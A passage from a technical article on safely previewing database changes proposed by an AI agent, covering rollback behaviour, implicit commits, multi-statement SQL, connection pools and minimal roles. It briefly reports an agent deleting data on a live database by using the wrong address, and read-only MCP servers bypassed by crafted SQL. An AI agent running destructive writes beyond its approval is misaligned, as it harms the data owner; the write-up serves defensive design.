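The first line shows zero rows however many were deleted, because it counts the rows that the Delete step passed on to the client, and a DELETE without RETURNING passes on none. PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN* shows the same zero in an example that updates 100 rows. The line below counts the orders that the scan found, and it would still show 13,200 if a trigger had cancelled some of the deletions.

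The last line shows that the deletion cascades to `order_items`. PostgreSQL called the foreign key's trigger once for each deleted order, and each call deleted all of that order's items, so 13,200 is again the number of orders, not items. If another table had a foreign key to `order_items`, PostgreSQL would print another trigger line with 21,120 calls, one for each deleted item.

With timing switched on, the trigger lines also show which part of a deletion is slow. In an example from *STOP! Trigger Time*, deleting one author took 14.1 milliseconds, including 14.0 for the foreign key trigger on the author's books. A common cause of slow cascades is a missing index on the child table. PostgreSQL doesn't create one for a foreign key automatically, and without it each trigger call has to search the whole table. For the shop, that would mean 13,200 searches through the order items.

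A program can request the output as JSON or XML and read the triggers from a list. An XML example on MetaCPAN, a directory of Perl software, includes a trigger named `foo_system_time_write_history`, which suggests that the statement also writes to a history table. A parser has to handle the decimals that version 18 added to row counts. In *V18 change on EXPLAIN ANALYZE* (Pegoraro), a user asked on the developers' mailing list what a fractional row count meant. When PostgreSQL runs a step of the plan several times, the output shows the average number of rows per run, so the reader has to multiply it by `loops` to get an approximate total.

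For most previews of a DELETE, running the statement normally with RETURNING and then running the statistics query is better than using EXPLAIN ANALYZE. The tool gets the sample rows, the number of orders and the number of items from one execution of the DELETE. EXPLAIN ANALYZE would discard the sample rows, so the tool would have to run the DELETE again to get them. EXPLAIN ANALYZE is more useful when a preview is unexpectedly slow.

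The similar commands in MySQL and Oracle follow different rules. MySQL's EXPLAIN only plans a DELETE. Its EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs the statement, but it doesn't support a DELETE from a single table, which rules out the shop's statement. Oracle's EXPLAIN PLAN stores a plan without executing anything. To get measured row counts, someone has to run the real statement with statistics collection on and then display the plan. In SQL\*Plus, Oracle's command-line client, the setting `AUTOTRACE TRACEONLY EXPLAIN` shows the plan of a SELECT without running it, but executes a DELETE.

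### Orders that the agent's role can't see

PostgreSQL's row-level security can restrict a role to certain rows of a table. The database silently adds the restriction to every query, so a role without access to a row gets the same answers as if the row didn't exist.

Suppose the agent's role can't see wholesale customers' orders, which include 1,200 of the cancelled ones. The preview reports 12,000 deletions. The approved statement deletes those 12,000 orders if the tool later runs it under the same role, but all 13,200 if an administrator runs it under an unrestricted role. The preview and the real write therefore need to use the same role.

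Using the same role doesn't solve the problem for cascades, because foreign keys bypass row-level security. If the role can see only 15,000 of the 21,120 items, counting before and after shows a loss of 15,000, while PostgreSQL deletes all 21,120. The per-transaction statistics give the full number because they count the rows the database deleted.

A tool can also set `row_security` to `off`. PostgreSQL then returns an error, instead of an incomplete count, whenever a restriction would have filtered the query. Despite its name, the setting doesn't give the role access to more rows.

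### The right number of the wrong orders

A correct count can belong to the wrong rows. Suppose the agent first counts the cancelled orders, gets 13,200, and then writes a deletion for that many rows but forgets the condition:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE id IN (
  SELECT id FROM orders ORDER BY id LIMIT 13200
);
```

The preview reports the number the owner expects. If cancellations are spread evenly, though, only 2,904 of the deleted orders were cancelled, and the other 10,296 were paid for or shipped. The tool can detect the error by checking for the result the owner asked for. A correct deletion leaves no cancelled orders and all 46,800 other orders, but this one would leave 10,296 cancelled orders.

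The owner or a fixed program should write this check, since the agent may repeat its own mistake in it.

Sample rows would probably expose the mistake too, since most of the deleted orders weren't cancelled. But a sample is much less likely to reveal a problem that affects only a few rows. Suppose 40 of the 13,200 cancelled orders belong to a wholesale customer whose records the shop must keep. A random sample of 10 rows, the default size in Teja-sudo's dry run, has about a 3 percent chance of including at least one of them. At the maximum of 20 rows, the chance is about 6 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes roughly 950 rows, far more than anyone would read on an approval page. The sample may not even be random, because a tool that keeps the first rows it receives often gets the oldest ones.

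Grouping the deleted rows does better here:

```sql
WITH gone AS (
  DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled'
  RETURNING customer_id
)
SELECT customer_id, count(*) FROM gone
GROUP BY customer_id ORDER BY count(*) DESC LIMIT 5;
```

The shop has 50,000 customers, so the average customer has far less than one cancelled order. A customer with 40 would very likely be at the top of the list. A tool could do the same with dates, amounts or other columns, and show the largest and smallest values next to a short sample. The grouping still has to use a column in which the unusual rows stand out. No query will find rows that are unusual only because of a contract the shop keeps on paper.

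### What to inspect after a structural change

EXPLAIN doesn't accept ALTER TABLE or DROP TABLE, and these statements return no row count. In PostgreSQL, a preview can instead compare the system catalogue before and after the change. A session can read its own uncommitted structural changes in the catalogue, just as it can read its own uncommitted changes to rows.

The comparison can reveal side effects that the statement's text doesn't show. For example, `ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN status` also drops any index that includes that column, even without `CASCADE`. Queries that relied on an index covering `status` and other columns might then slow down. A tool that lists indexes, constraints and columns before and after the statement would show the lost index.

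CASCADE also means different things in different statements. `DROP TABLE orders CASCADE` removes the orders table and the foreign key that pointed to it, but keeps all 96,000 order items, which still contain the numbers of the deleted orders. PostgreSQL reports the dropped foreign key in a notice, which a tool should pass on to the reviewer. The operator can also install an event trigger, which runs in response to structural changes, to record every object that a statement drops.

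Two further queries show how disruptive the change would be:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT pg_relation_filenode('orders');   -- 16402
ALTER TABLE orders
  ADD COLUMN ref uuid DEFAULT gen_random_uuid();
SELECT pg_relation_filenode('orders');   -- 16431
SELECT mode FROM pg_locks
WHERE pid = pg_backend_pid() AND relation = 'orders'::regclass;
-- AccessExclusiveLock, among others
ROLLBACK;
```

`pg_relation_filenode` returns the number of the file in which PostgreSQL stores the table. A new number here means that PostgreSQL rewrote the whole table, because each existing order needed its own random identifier. With a fixed default such as `false`, it would have stored the value once in the catalogue and kept the file. The difference in time is small for 60,000 orders but can be hours for a billion rows. The last query lists the locks on the table, including one that blocks even readers until the transaction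 ends.

A change can be slow even if the file number stays the same. When someone adds a rule that every order must satisfy, PostgreSQL normally reads the whole table to check it but rewrites nothing. The preview's duration shows how long this check takes.

None of these checks looks at the values in the table. The following statement shortens every status to four characters:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders
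  ALTER COLUMN status TYPE varchar(4) USING left(status, 4);
```

The catalogue comparison shows a new column type, and the file number shows that the table was rewritten. Neither shows that "cancelled" has become "canc" and that the shop's query for cancelled orders now finds nothing. To detect this, the tool has to query the data as it would after a DML statement, for instance by counting the orders in each status before and after the change.

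## Schema changes that commit by themselves in MySQL and Oracle

Comparing the catalogue before and after a schema change works in PostgreSQL because it can roll the change back. MySQL and Oracle can't roll back an ALTER TABLE. The statement also triggers an implicit commit, which means the database automatically commits everything the transaction did before it. A preview that deletes the shop's orders and then runs an ALTER TABLE would therefore delete them permanently.

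### A DELETE and an ALTER TABLE in MySQL

Suppose the shop runs on MySQL. The owner asks the agent to clear out the cancelled orders and to start recording the date of each cancellation. The agent writes a DELETE and an ALTER TABLE, and the tool wraps both in a preview transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
-- Query OK, 13200 rows affected
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN cancelled_at datetime;
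-- Query OK, 0 rows affected
ROLLBACK;
-- Query OK, 0 rows affected
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
-- 46800
```

The DELETE runs inside the transaction that BEGIN opened. When MySQL receives the ALTER TABLE, it commits that transaction, which makes the deletion permanent. It then adds the column and commits again. By the time the tool sends ROLLBACK, there is nothing left to undo. PostgreSQL would print a warning at this point, but MySQL returns "Query OK", just as it does after a successful rollback. The tool then shows the owner a proposal to delete 13,200 orders that have already been deleted.

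Statements after the ALTER TABLE can also survive a rollback. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL* reproduces a session on MySQL 5.0 in which someone opens a transaction, creates a table, inserts a row and rolls back. The table and the row both survive, because the session returned to autocommit after the CREATE TABLE and the INSERT committed on its own. In a second session, on version 5.5, the table survives but the row doesn't. The more likely reason is that autocommit was switched off in the second session, though the wiki credits the newer version. With autocommit off, MySQL opens a new transaction after the implicit commit, so a ROLLBACK undoes the statements that followed the schema change. That wouldn't help the shop, because its DELETE came before the ALTER TABLE.

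A single TRUNCATE TABLE statement can do the same damage, because MySQL treats it as DDL even though it looks like a fast DELETE. A preview of `TRUNCATE TABLE order_items` would permanently remove all 96,000 items in MySQL, but in PostgreSQL the rollback would restore them.

### Other statements that commit in MySQL

The current manual from MySQL names about 60 statements that commit an open transaction, and many of them don't change the structure of anything:

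| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Structure | CREATE TABLE, ALTER TABLE, DROP INDEX, CREATE TRIGGER, RENAME TABLE, TRUNCATE TABLE |
| Accounts and permissions | CREATE USER, GRANT, REVOKE, SET PASSWORD |
| Transactions and locks | BEGIN, START TRANSACTION, LOCK TABLES, SET autocommit = 1 (if it was off) |
| Maintenance | ANALYZE TABLE, CHECK TABLE, OPTIMIZE TABLE, FLUSH |
| Replication | START REPLICA, STOP REPLICA |
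| Data loading | LOAD DATA, but only into tables of the NDB cluster engine |

ANALYZE TABLE is easy to overlook because it only refreshes the statistics that MySQL uses to plan queries, but an agent has a good reason to run it after a large DELETE. BEGIN is on the list because MySQL has no nested transactions. If the agent's SQL contains a DELETE, then a BEGIN, then an UPDATE, the agent's BEGIN commits the DELETE, and the tool's ROLLBACK undoes only the UPDATE. In PostgreSQL, a BEGIN inside an open transaction only produces a warning.

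CREATE TEMPORARY TABLE and DROP TEMPORARY TABLE don't commit the open transaction, but a rollback doesn't undo them either. If the agent collects order numbers in a temporary table `to_delete` during a preview, the table remains after the rollback until the session ends, and a second preview on the same connection fails when it tries to create the table again. ALTER TABLE and CREATE INDEX do commit, even on a temporary table, so an agent that deletes the orders and then adds an index to `to_delete` has made the deletion permanent.

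MariaDB's *SQL statements Causing an Implicit Commit* describes the same behaviour in MariaDB, a database that split off from MySQL in 2009.

### Atomic DDL is not transactional DDL

MySQL 8.0 introduced "atomic DDL", which protects schema changes against crashes. It does not let a developer roll them back, though the name could suggest that. To change a table, MySQL updates its data dictionary (the record of which tables and columns exist), the storage engine's own data, and the binary log, from which other servers copy changes. Earlier versions kept parts of this information in plain files and non-transactional tables, as MySQL explains, and had to commit at intermediate points, so a crash between those points could leave a table half changed. Since 8.0, all three updates take effect together or not at all, provided the table uses InnoDB, MySQL's default storage engine.

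The guarantee covers one statement. If `old_orders` doesn't exist, `DROP TABLE order_items, old_orders` in MySQL 5.7 drops `order_items` and then reports an error about the missing table. MySQL 8.0 checks for missing tables first, according to MySQL's developer blog, so it reports the error and leaves `order_items` alone. But it still commits the open transaction before running the statement. If the DROP TABLE followed the agent's DELETE, it would fail without dropping anything, but the deletion of the 13,200 orders would already be committed.

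The *MySQL 5.7 Reference Manual* explains that the implicit commit gives each of these statements its own transaction "because it cannot be rolled back anyway". The current manual keeps the sentence but drops that reason. MySQL can now undo an unfinished schema change after a crash, but users have no command to undo a finished one. *Data Definition Statements*, a MySQL 5.7 page on replication, warns that "one cannot optimistically execute DDL statements and later roll back". A preview tries to do exactly that, and it remains impossible in the current version.

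### Oracle commits even when the schema change fails

Oracle starts a transaction with the first statement that changes data, so a preview there doesn't need a BEGIN. Otherwise, the shop's two statements have the same result as in MySQL, with 46,800 orders, a new column and a ROLLBACK that undoes nothing.

Oracle's *COMMIT* gives the exact rule. Oracle commits before any DDL statement that is syntactically valid, even if the statement then fails, and commits again only if it succeeds. The outcome for the deleted orders therefore depends on the kind of mistake the agent makes:

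| The agent's second statement | Result | Orders after ROLLBACK |
|---|---|---|
| `ALTER TABEL orders ADD (cancelled_at date)` | Syntax error, no commit | 60,000 |
| `ALTER TABLE orders ADD (status varchar2(20))` | Commit, then an error because the column exists | 46,800 |
| `ALTER TABLE orders ADD (cancelled_at date)` | Commit, new column, second commit | 46,800 |

The case in the middle row is the worst for a reviewer because the tool receives an error message, and anyone who reads it will reasonably assume that the preview failed and changed nothing.

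By the same rule, revoking the agent's permission to alter tables doesn't prevent the commit. The ALTER TABLE is still syntactically valid, so Oracle commits the DELETE before reporting that the permission is missing.

Oracle also counts more statements as DDL than most people expect. The list in Oracle's *Types of SQL Statements* includes TRUNCATE, GRANT, REVOKE, ANALYZE, AUDIT, PURGE and COMMENT, which attaches a description to a table or column. If an agent deletes the cancelled orders and then uses COMMENT to document what "cancelled" means, the COMMENT statement commits the deletion. ALTER SESSION and ALTER SYSTEM, which change settings, are exceptions and don't commit.

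Most of Oracle's own tools also commit the open transaction when the user exits normally, so a preview script without its final ROLLBACK makes the deletion permanent. If the program crashes instead, Oracle rolls the transaction back.

Oracle's edition-based redefinition, available since version 11g Release 2, keeps several versions of objects such as views and stored procedures in the same database, so developers can try out changes to them while the live versions stay in use. It doesn't keep versions of a table's columns, so it can't preview the shop's ALTER TABLE.

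### Where schema changes do roll back

In PostgreSQL, the same two statements followed by a ROLLBACK leave 60,000 orders and no new column. PostgreSQL can undo schema changes because it keeps versions of system catalogue rows, as it does for other rows, and deletes a dropped table's files only at commit. The PostgreSQL wiki lists two exceptions: creating or dropping a database, and creating or dropping a tablespace (a directory in which PostgreSQL stores tables).

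SQL Server also rolls back most DDL. Microsoft's *Transact-SQL Statements Allowed in Transactions*, written for the 2005 version, lists a few statements that can't run in an explicit transaction, including CREATE DATABASE, BACKUP, RESTORE and the commands for full-text indexes. SQL Server returns an error for these without committing anything.

The isolation level can also restrict schema changes. SQL Server doesn't keep old versions of its metadata, so under snapshot isolation it forbids ALTER TABLE, CREATE INDEX and several similar statements inside an explicit transaction. Gigoyan (2021) notes that they still work as single statements. A tool might well choose snapshot isolation because it gives stable counts before and after a DELETE, as Repeatable Read does in PostgreSQL, but it would then have to switch to the default level for schema changes.

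SQLite, which stores a whole database in one file, also rolls back DDL. In a mailing-list post, *Comparison of PostgreSQL with other top 3 DBMS*, Duncan (2015) considers this trivially easy for SQLite because only one user can write at a time. Db2, Informix and Firebird also have transactional DDL, according to the PostgreSQL wiki.

### PostgreSQL statements that refuse to run in a transaction

Some PostgreSQL commands can't run inside a transaction block, the stretch between BEGIN and COMMIT or ROLLBACK. The main ones are:

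| Statement | Why it needs to run alone |
|---|---|
| CREATE DATABASE, DROP DATABASE, CREATE TABLESPACE, DROP TABLESPACE | They create or remove directories, which a rollback can't restore |
| CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY, DROP INDEX CONCURRENTLY, REINDEX CONCURRENTLY | They use several transactions of their own so that other users can keep writing |
| ALTER TABLE ... DETACH PARTITION CONCURRENTLY | It also uses more than one transaction |
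| VACUUM | It manages its own transactions as it cleans up tables |
| REINDEX DATABASE, CLUSTER without a table name | They commit after each table |
| ALTER SYSTEM | It writes to a configuration file |
| CREATE SUBSCRIPTION with its default settings | It reserves a replication slot on another server |

A preview of any of these fails harmlessly:

```sql
BEGIN;
CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY ON orders (status);
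-- ERROR:  CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY cannot run inside
--         a transaction block
ROLLBACK;
```

Any DELETE earlier in the same transaction rolls back too. But the reviewer learns nothing about the index. The tool can't run the approved statement inside a transaction either, so it needs a separate way to run such commands.

The error can also lead an agent to write a worse statement. The obvious fix is to delete CONCURRENTLY, which lets the preview succeed. But if the owner approves that version, the shop can't record new orders while PostgreSQL builds the index, which could take hours on a very large table. A better tool would run the plain CREATE INDEX only on a copy and keep CONCURRENTLY in the statement for the live database. The test on the copy would still reveal problems such as duplicate values in a unique index.

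Since version 12, PostgreSQL has allowed ALTER TYPE ... ADD VALUE to add a value to an existing enum (a fixed list of allowed values) inside a transaction block, but no statement can use the new value until the transaction commits. If the shop's order statuses were an enum, an agent couldn't add "archived" and preview moving orders to it in the same transaction. The preview would report an error, even though the change works when split into two transactions.

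### CockroachDB looks like PostgreSQL but commits like MySQL

CockroachDB is a distributed database that supports PostgreSQL's network protocol and much of its SQL, so a preview tool written for PostgreSQL can often connect to it without changes. But when the `autocommit_before_ddl` setting is on, CockroachDB commits the open transaction before it runs a schema change, and the tool can no longer roll back the writes made before that change. Cockroach Labs' *SET {session variable}* lists "on" as the default in version 26.1, and the default was the same in version 25.2.

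With the default, the shop's preview permanently deletes the orders and adds the column. The setting also makes CockroachDB return a warning instead of the usual error when a ROLLBACK runs outside a transaction, so a tool that ignores warnings, as many do, wouldn't detect the problem. A client library may detect it by accident. LegendEffects reports in *Transactions fail with autocommit_before_ddl (default for v25)* that PHP's database library stopped with "No active transaction", but only after the commit had happened.

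An operator can switch the setting off for all roles:

```sql
ALTER ROLE ALL SET autocommit_before_ddl = false;
```

This protects the DELETE but doesn't make the preview of the schema change reliable. CockroachDB carries out most schema changes as background jobs, so a change can spread across its servers without blocking other users. Cockroach Labs' *Online Schema Changes* gives the example of a table that holds the values 1, 2 and 3. One transaction adds a rule that values must be unique, inserts a second 3 and commits. The commit returns an error, yet the second 3 is in the table and the rule isn't. A preview of the same transaction would roll back before the commit, so the reviewer wouldn't see the error. CREATE TABLE and CREATE INDEX are exceptions and have the same all-or-nothing guarantee as ordinary statements.

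YugabyteDB, another distributed database compatible with PostgreSQL, can roll back DDL, but Yugabyte's *Transactional DDL* describes the feature as "early access" and off by default. Compatibility with PostgreSQL's SQL therefore doesn't guarantee that a ROLLBACK will undo an ALTER TABLE. The tool's developer has to test this on each system, using a disposable table.

For the shop, a preview of the DELETE followed by the ALTER TABLE leaves the following behind:

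| System | Orders after ROLLBACK | New column |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 60,000 | No |
| SQL Server, default isolation | 60,000 | No |
| SQL Server, snapshot isolation | 60,000 | No, the ALTER TABLE fails |
| SQLite | 60,000 | No |
| MySQL and MariaDB | 46,800 | Yes |
| Oracle | 46,800 | Yes, unless the ALTER TABLE fails |
| CockroachDB, default setting | 46,800 | Yes |
| CockroachDB, `autocommit_before_ddl` off | 60,000 | No |

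### Checking the statement before BEGIN

A preview tool has to recognise a schema change before it opens the transaction, because by the time the database responds, the commit has already happened. The tool should refuse to preview DDL at all on systems with implicit commits (MySQL, MariaDB, Oracle, CockroachDB by default and, among the cloud warehouses, Snowflake).

The safest way to classify a statement is with the database's own parser, because other parsers may read the text differently. For instance, MySQL executes the contents of comments that begin with `/*!`, so `/*! TRUNCATE TABLE order_items */` empties the table, even though a general SQL parser treats it as a comment. Finding table names in SQL text is simpler but still error-prone. The developer of *sw-postgres-mcp* had to strengthen its code for this several times to handle names in quotation marks or with Unicode escapes.

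For PostgreSQL, the open-source library libpg_query packages the server's parser for use in other programs. In MySQL 8, the function `STATEMENT_DIGEST_TEXT()` parses a statement without running it and returns a standardised version, whose first words give the statement's type. In Oracle, the PARSE procedure in the DBMS_SQL package executes DDL as soon as it parses it, so a tool that called PARSE to check for an ALTER TABLE would alter the table. Oracle's client library is safer because it can report a statement's type before sending the statement to the server.

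The tool should then accept only the statement types known to be safe (SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE) and refuse everything else. A list of forbidden statements would have to include all 60 or so from MySQL's manual and be updated whenever a new version adds one. The tool also has to classify every statement in the agent's text, since an ALTER TABLE can follow a DELETE.

This check can't detect a TRUNCATE TABLE inside a stored procedure, because the parser reads only the call, such as `CALL archive_orders()`. A tool should refuse such calls unless someone has read the procedure.

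MySQL offers a second line of defence. XA transactions exist to coordinate one change across several databases, and MySQL forbids statements with an implicit commit while one is active. If the tool opens its preview with XA START instead of BEGIN, the ALTER TABLE fails before it commits anything:

```sql
XA START 'preview';
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN cancelled_at datetime;
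-- ERROR 1399 (XAE07): XAER_RMFAIL ...
XA END 'preview';
XA ROLLBACK 'preview';
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
-- 60000
```

This also stops a TRUNCATE TABLE inside a stored procedure. MariaDB has the same restriction and returns error 1400. XA should supplement the parser check, not replace it, because an agent that can send any SQL can also end the XA transaction itself.

### Rehearsing the schema change on a copy

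On MySQL, the tool can still preview the shop's DELETE alone by rolling it back. The ALTER TABLE has to be tested on a copy of the database, where committing it doesn't affect the live one. The operator restores a recent backup to a second server with the same MySQL version and settings, and the tool runs and commits both statements there. It then counts rows, compares the structure before and after, and records how long the change took. A copy without data is enough to find a duplicate column name, but the copy must include the existing orders to check whether they would break a new rule.

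The tool must also connect to the right server. In the July deletion, the agent gave Prisma the address of the live database when it should have given the address of a disposable one. The operator should set the copy's address in the tool's configuration, where the agent can't change it, and give the tool a password that doesn't work on the live server. The tool can also check for a marker table that exists only in the copy and stop if the table is missing.

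Even after a successful rehearsal, MySQL can't apply both changes as a single all-or-nothing operation. *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back*, a page of the MySQL manual, advises developers to keep such statements out of their transactions. The tool should ask the owner to approve the two changes separately and run the ALTER TABLE first. If it fails on the live server, the cancelled orders will not have been deleted.

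## Commits in the agent's own SQL and connections that lose the transaction

In PostgreSQL, an ALTER TABLE stays inside the preview transaction, but a COMMIT in the agent's own SQL still ends it. Agents have a good reason to write one. A migration script normally starts with BEGIN and ends with COMMIT so that its steps take effect together or not at all. Suppose the shop's agent writes such a script and the preview tool passes it on whole:

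```sql
BEGIN;      -- from the tool
BEGIN;      -- the script starts here
-- WARNING:  there is already a transaction in progress
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN cancelled_at timestamptz;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
-- DELETE 13200
COMMIT;     -- the script ends here
ROLLBACK;   -- from the tool
-- WARNING:  there is no transaction in progress
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
-- 46800
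```

The script's BEGIN has no effect, but its COMMIT ends the tool's transaction before the ROLLBACK arrives.

The tool cannot intervene between statements, because many database libraries accept several statements in one string and send them to the server as one message. PostgreSQL's *Message Flow* explains that the server runs them in order. If a COMMIT or ROLLBACK in the message closes the open transaction, the remaining statements run in a new one, which PostgreSQL commits at the end of the message unless there is an error. A ROLLBACK in the script is therefore dangerous too. For example, an agent might test a DELETE, roll it back and run it again in the same script, and the second DELETE would be permanent.

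An error can hide the commit, as with a failed ALTER TABLE in Oracle. This happens if the script deletes the orders, commits, and then refers to a column that doesn't exist. A misspelled keyword in the same place would do no harm, because PostgreSQL checks the syntax of the whole message before running any of it.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reported this weakness in the read-only mode of Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL. The server still had about 21,000 weekly downloads after Anthropic retired it.

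### One statement per call

PostgreSQL's second way to receive SQL is the extended query protocol, which it uses for prepared statements. The client sends the SQL text, then any parameter values, then the command to execute. The server returns a syntax error if the text contains more than one statement. This is a stronger check than searching the text for semicolons, which also appear inside strings and function bodies.

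The developer has to check that the library uses this protocol. The JavaScript library node-postgres sends a plain string the old way, so Datadog Security Labs proposed giving each query a name, which forces a prepared statement. The standard Java driver for PostgreSQL splits a string into its statements and sends each one in a separate message, so the whole script still runs.

The extended protocol also accepts a COMMIT that arrives alone, so a tool that lets the agent send several calls within one preview transaction needs a parser that recognises transaction control. *postgres mcp* uses the extended protocol, parses each statement with PostgreSQL's own parser, and always rejects BEGIN, COMMIT, ROLLBACK and SAVEPOINT. The operator can relax 23 other rules in the configuration, but not this one.

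Its list also includes PREPARE TRANSACTION, which detaches a transaction from its connection so that someone can commit it later, even from another connection. The tool's ROLLBACK would then have nothing to undo, and the deleted orders would stay locked until someone committed or rolled back the detached transaction. PostgreSQL disables the command by default.

Every tool in *sw-postgres-mcp* rejects input with several statements, so users cannot preview an UPDATE and an INSERT that depends on it as one unit, according to the documentation. A tool can avoid this limitation by splitting the script itself and running the statements one by one inside its own transaction. postgast, a Python library built on libpg_query, can split the script with PostgreSQL's parser.

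For the shop's script, the tool could drop the BEGIN and the COMMIT, since they enclose everything else. It should reject a script with a COMMIT in the middle, because the later steps may work only after the earlier ones are permanent. The plan token should cover the exact list of statements that ran, in order.

### A fresh connection after each call

The same repair closes the database connection after every call instead of returning it to a pool of open connections kept for reuse. An agent might switch off the statement timeout for a slow migration. If its script then commits and the connection returns to the pool, the timeout stays off, and the next preview on that connection runs without a time limit.

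Closing the connection also makes PostgreSQL roll back anything that a crashed tool left unfinished. Opening a new connection usually takes milliseconds, which hardly matters when a human will read the result. None of this can undo changes that a COMMIT has already made permanent.

### What a minimal role can still do

Database permissions can stop a read-only tool from writing even when a statement runs outside its transaction, but they can't protect a preview this way because its role must be able to write. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US physics laboratory, starts every transaction on its MCP server as read-only and connects under a role that may only run SELECT, so a DELETE that runs outside the transaction still fails.

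AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin from September, gives advice for both kinds of role. AWS's PostgreSQL server for agents relied on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, so crafted SQL could change data in read-only use. The bulletin recommends updating the server and using a role with as few privileges as possible. For reading, that means a role limited to SELECT and forced read-only transactions. A preview can't use such a role because it has to run the write before rolling it back.

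The advice for writing is still useful. AWS tells operators to grant only the INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE rights that the task needs, on the tables that need them, and never to connect as a superuser. For the shop's deletion, two rights on one table are enough:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON orders TO shop_preview;
```

If the rollback fails, this role can't have changed the customers, truncated a table or dropped one, but it could have deleted all 60,000 orders and, through the cascade, all 96,000 items. Although the role has no rights on `order_items`, PostgreSQL runs the cascade with the rights of that table's owner.

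The operator can limit the damage further with row-level security that lets the role delete only rows whose status is "cancelled". If a rollback failed, the shop would lose at most the 13,200 orders that the owner wanted to remove anyway. The operator would also have to write rules for the shop's other roles, since row-level security hides every row from an ordinary role that has no rule.

Cockroach Labs gives another reason to rely on grants. According to the documentation for its MCP server, the server can't distinguish a call the user wanted from one the agent made because it read malicious instructions, but the role's permissions limit both.

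Minimal roles protect much less against damage from migrations. PostgreSQL has no separate permission for ALTER TABLE, so the role has to own the table or belong to the role that does, and an owner can do anything to the table. The operator should therefore use one role for row changes and another for migrations, and give the migration role only to the tool that previews migrations.

### BEGIN on one connection, DELETE on another

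A preview can also lose its transaction when the agent's SQL contains no COMMIT at all. The documentation of node-postgres, the PostgreSQL library mentioned above, warns developers not to run transactions through `pool.query`, because that method may use a different connection each time. For the shop, this could happen:

| Statement | Connection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | A | Opens a transaction |
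| DELETE | B | Deletes 13,200 orders and commits at once |
| ROLLBACK | A | Ends an empty transaction without a warning |

A developer could easily miss this in testing because, with one user and an otherwise idle pool, the three statements usually get the same connection and the preview works. It fails once several calls compete for connections. Another call may also borrow connection A before the ROLLBACK, which then discards that call's changes.

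The mistake occurs in practice. In *Strange behavior of transcations* (Jackson, 2022), a developer asked PostgreSQL's mailing list about odd results with node-postgres, and one reply tentatively suggested that he was misusing the connection pool. The remedy is to reserve one connection for the preview and send every statement through it. Drivers that send each statement as a separate web request can't do this, so a preview needs a different driver or a function that sends the whole transaction at once.

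Some installations also put a pooler, a program that shares a few server connections among many clients, between the tool and the database. According to the *Features* page of PgBouncer, a popular pooler, a client keeps its server connection until it disconnects in session pooling, and until the transaction ends in transaction pooling. Either is long enough for a preview. But if the agent's SQL commits early in transaction pooling, PgBouncer takes the connection back, and the tool's ROLLBACK may reach a different one. According to Pigsty's *Features*, a copy of the same documentation, statement pooling doesn't allow transactions of more than one statement, so a preview can't run in that mode.

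### Libraries that commit on their own

Psycopg, the most common PostgreSQL library for Python, opens a transaction automatically. Its `with` block for a connection commits when the block ends without an error. If a developer puts the DELETE in such a block and forgets to roll back, the tool commits every successful preview. In version 3, setting `force_rollback=True` on a transaction block makes it roll back even if it succeeds.

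In Java, the clean-up code can cause the commit. A tool typically switches autocommit off before the preview and on again afterwards. Java's database standard requires a driver to commit the open transaction when this setting changes, so the tool has to roll back before it switches autocommit on. If it rolls back afterwards, every preview deletes the orders.

Automatic reconnection is another risk. If the connection breaks after BEGIN, a library that silently reconnects and resends the DELETE runs it under autocommit. A preview tool should turn off automatic reconnection and start over after a lost connection.

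### Procedures and SQL Server's nested transactions

A parser that rejects COMMIT can't detect one inside a stored procedure. PostgreSQL returns an error if a procedure tries to commit while the caller's transaction block is open, so the preview fails but does no harm. In MySQL and Oracle, the procedure's COMMIT makes everything in the preview permanent. The XA transactions described for MySQL's schema changes also prevent this, because MySQL rejects an ordinary COMMIT while one is active. In Oracle, the tool can prevent it by running `ALTER SESSION DISABLE COMMIT IN PROCEDURE` before the preview.

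SQL Server counts how many transactions the connection has opened, in a variable called `@@TRANCOUNT`. A COMMIT makes changes permanent only if the count is 1, as Microsoft's *COMMIT TRANSACTION (Transact-SQL)* explains. At any higher count, it just lowers the count by one. The agent's script with its own BEGIN and COMMIT is therefore harmless here:

```sql
BEGIN TRANSACTION;   -- from the tool, count 1
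BEGIN TRANSACTION;   -- from the script, count 2
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
COMMIT;              -- from the script, count 1
ROLLBACK;            -- from the tool, count 0
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
-- 60000
```

The protection depends on the script having as many BEGINs as COMMITs. One COMMIT too many commits the preview.

A ROLLBACK in a nested transaction undoes everything back to the tool's BEGIN and sets the transaction count to 0. Many procedures contain a ROLLBACK that runs when something goes wrong. According to Microsoft's *ROLLBACK TRANSACTION (Transact-SQL)*, the statements after the procedure call still run, and under autocommit they are permanent. If the agent's SQL calls such a procedure and then deletes the orders, a failure in the procedure makes the DELETE permanent, even though the tool was only meant to preview it.

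SQL Server does signal this with error 266, which Microsoft's *Rollbacks and Commits in Stored Procedures and Triggers* says appears when a procedure ends with a different transaction count than it started with. The tool should send the agent's statements one at a time, check the count after each, and stop if it has changed.

### Detecting a lost transaction

A tool can detect most of these faults by asking the database which transaction it is in. In PostgreSQL, `pg_current_xact_id()` returns the current transaction's number. A statement outside a transaction block gets a new number each time, so two equal readings in a row show that a transaction is open:

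```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT pg_current_xact_id();   -- 88120
SELECT pg_current_xact_id();   -- 88120
WITH gone AS (
  DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled'
  RETURNING id
)
SELECT count(*), pg_current_xact_id() FROM gone;
-- 13200 | 88120
SELECT pg_current_xact_id();   -- 88120
ROLLBACK AND CHAIN;
ROLLBACK;
```

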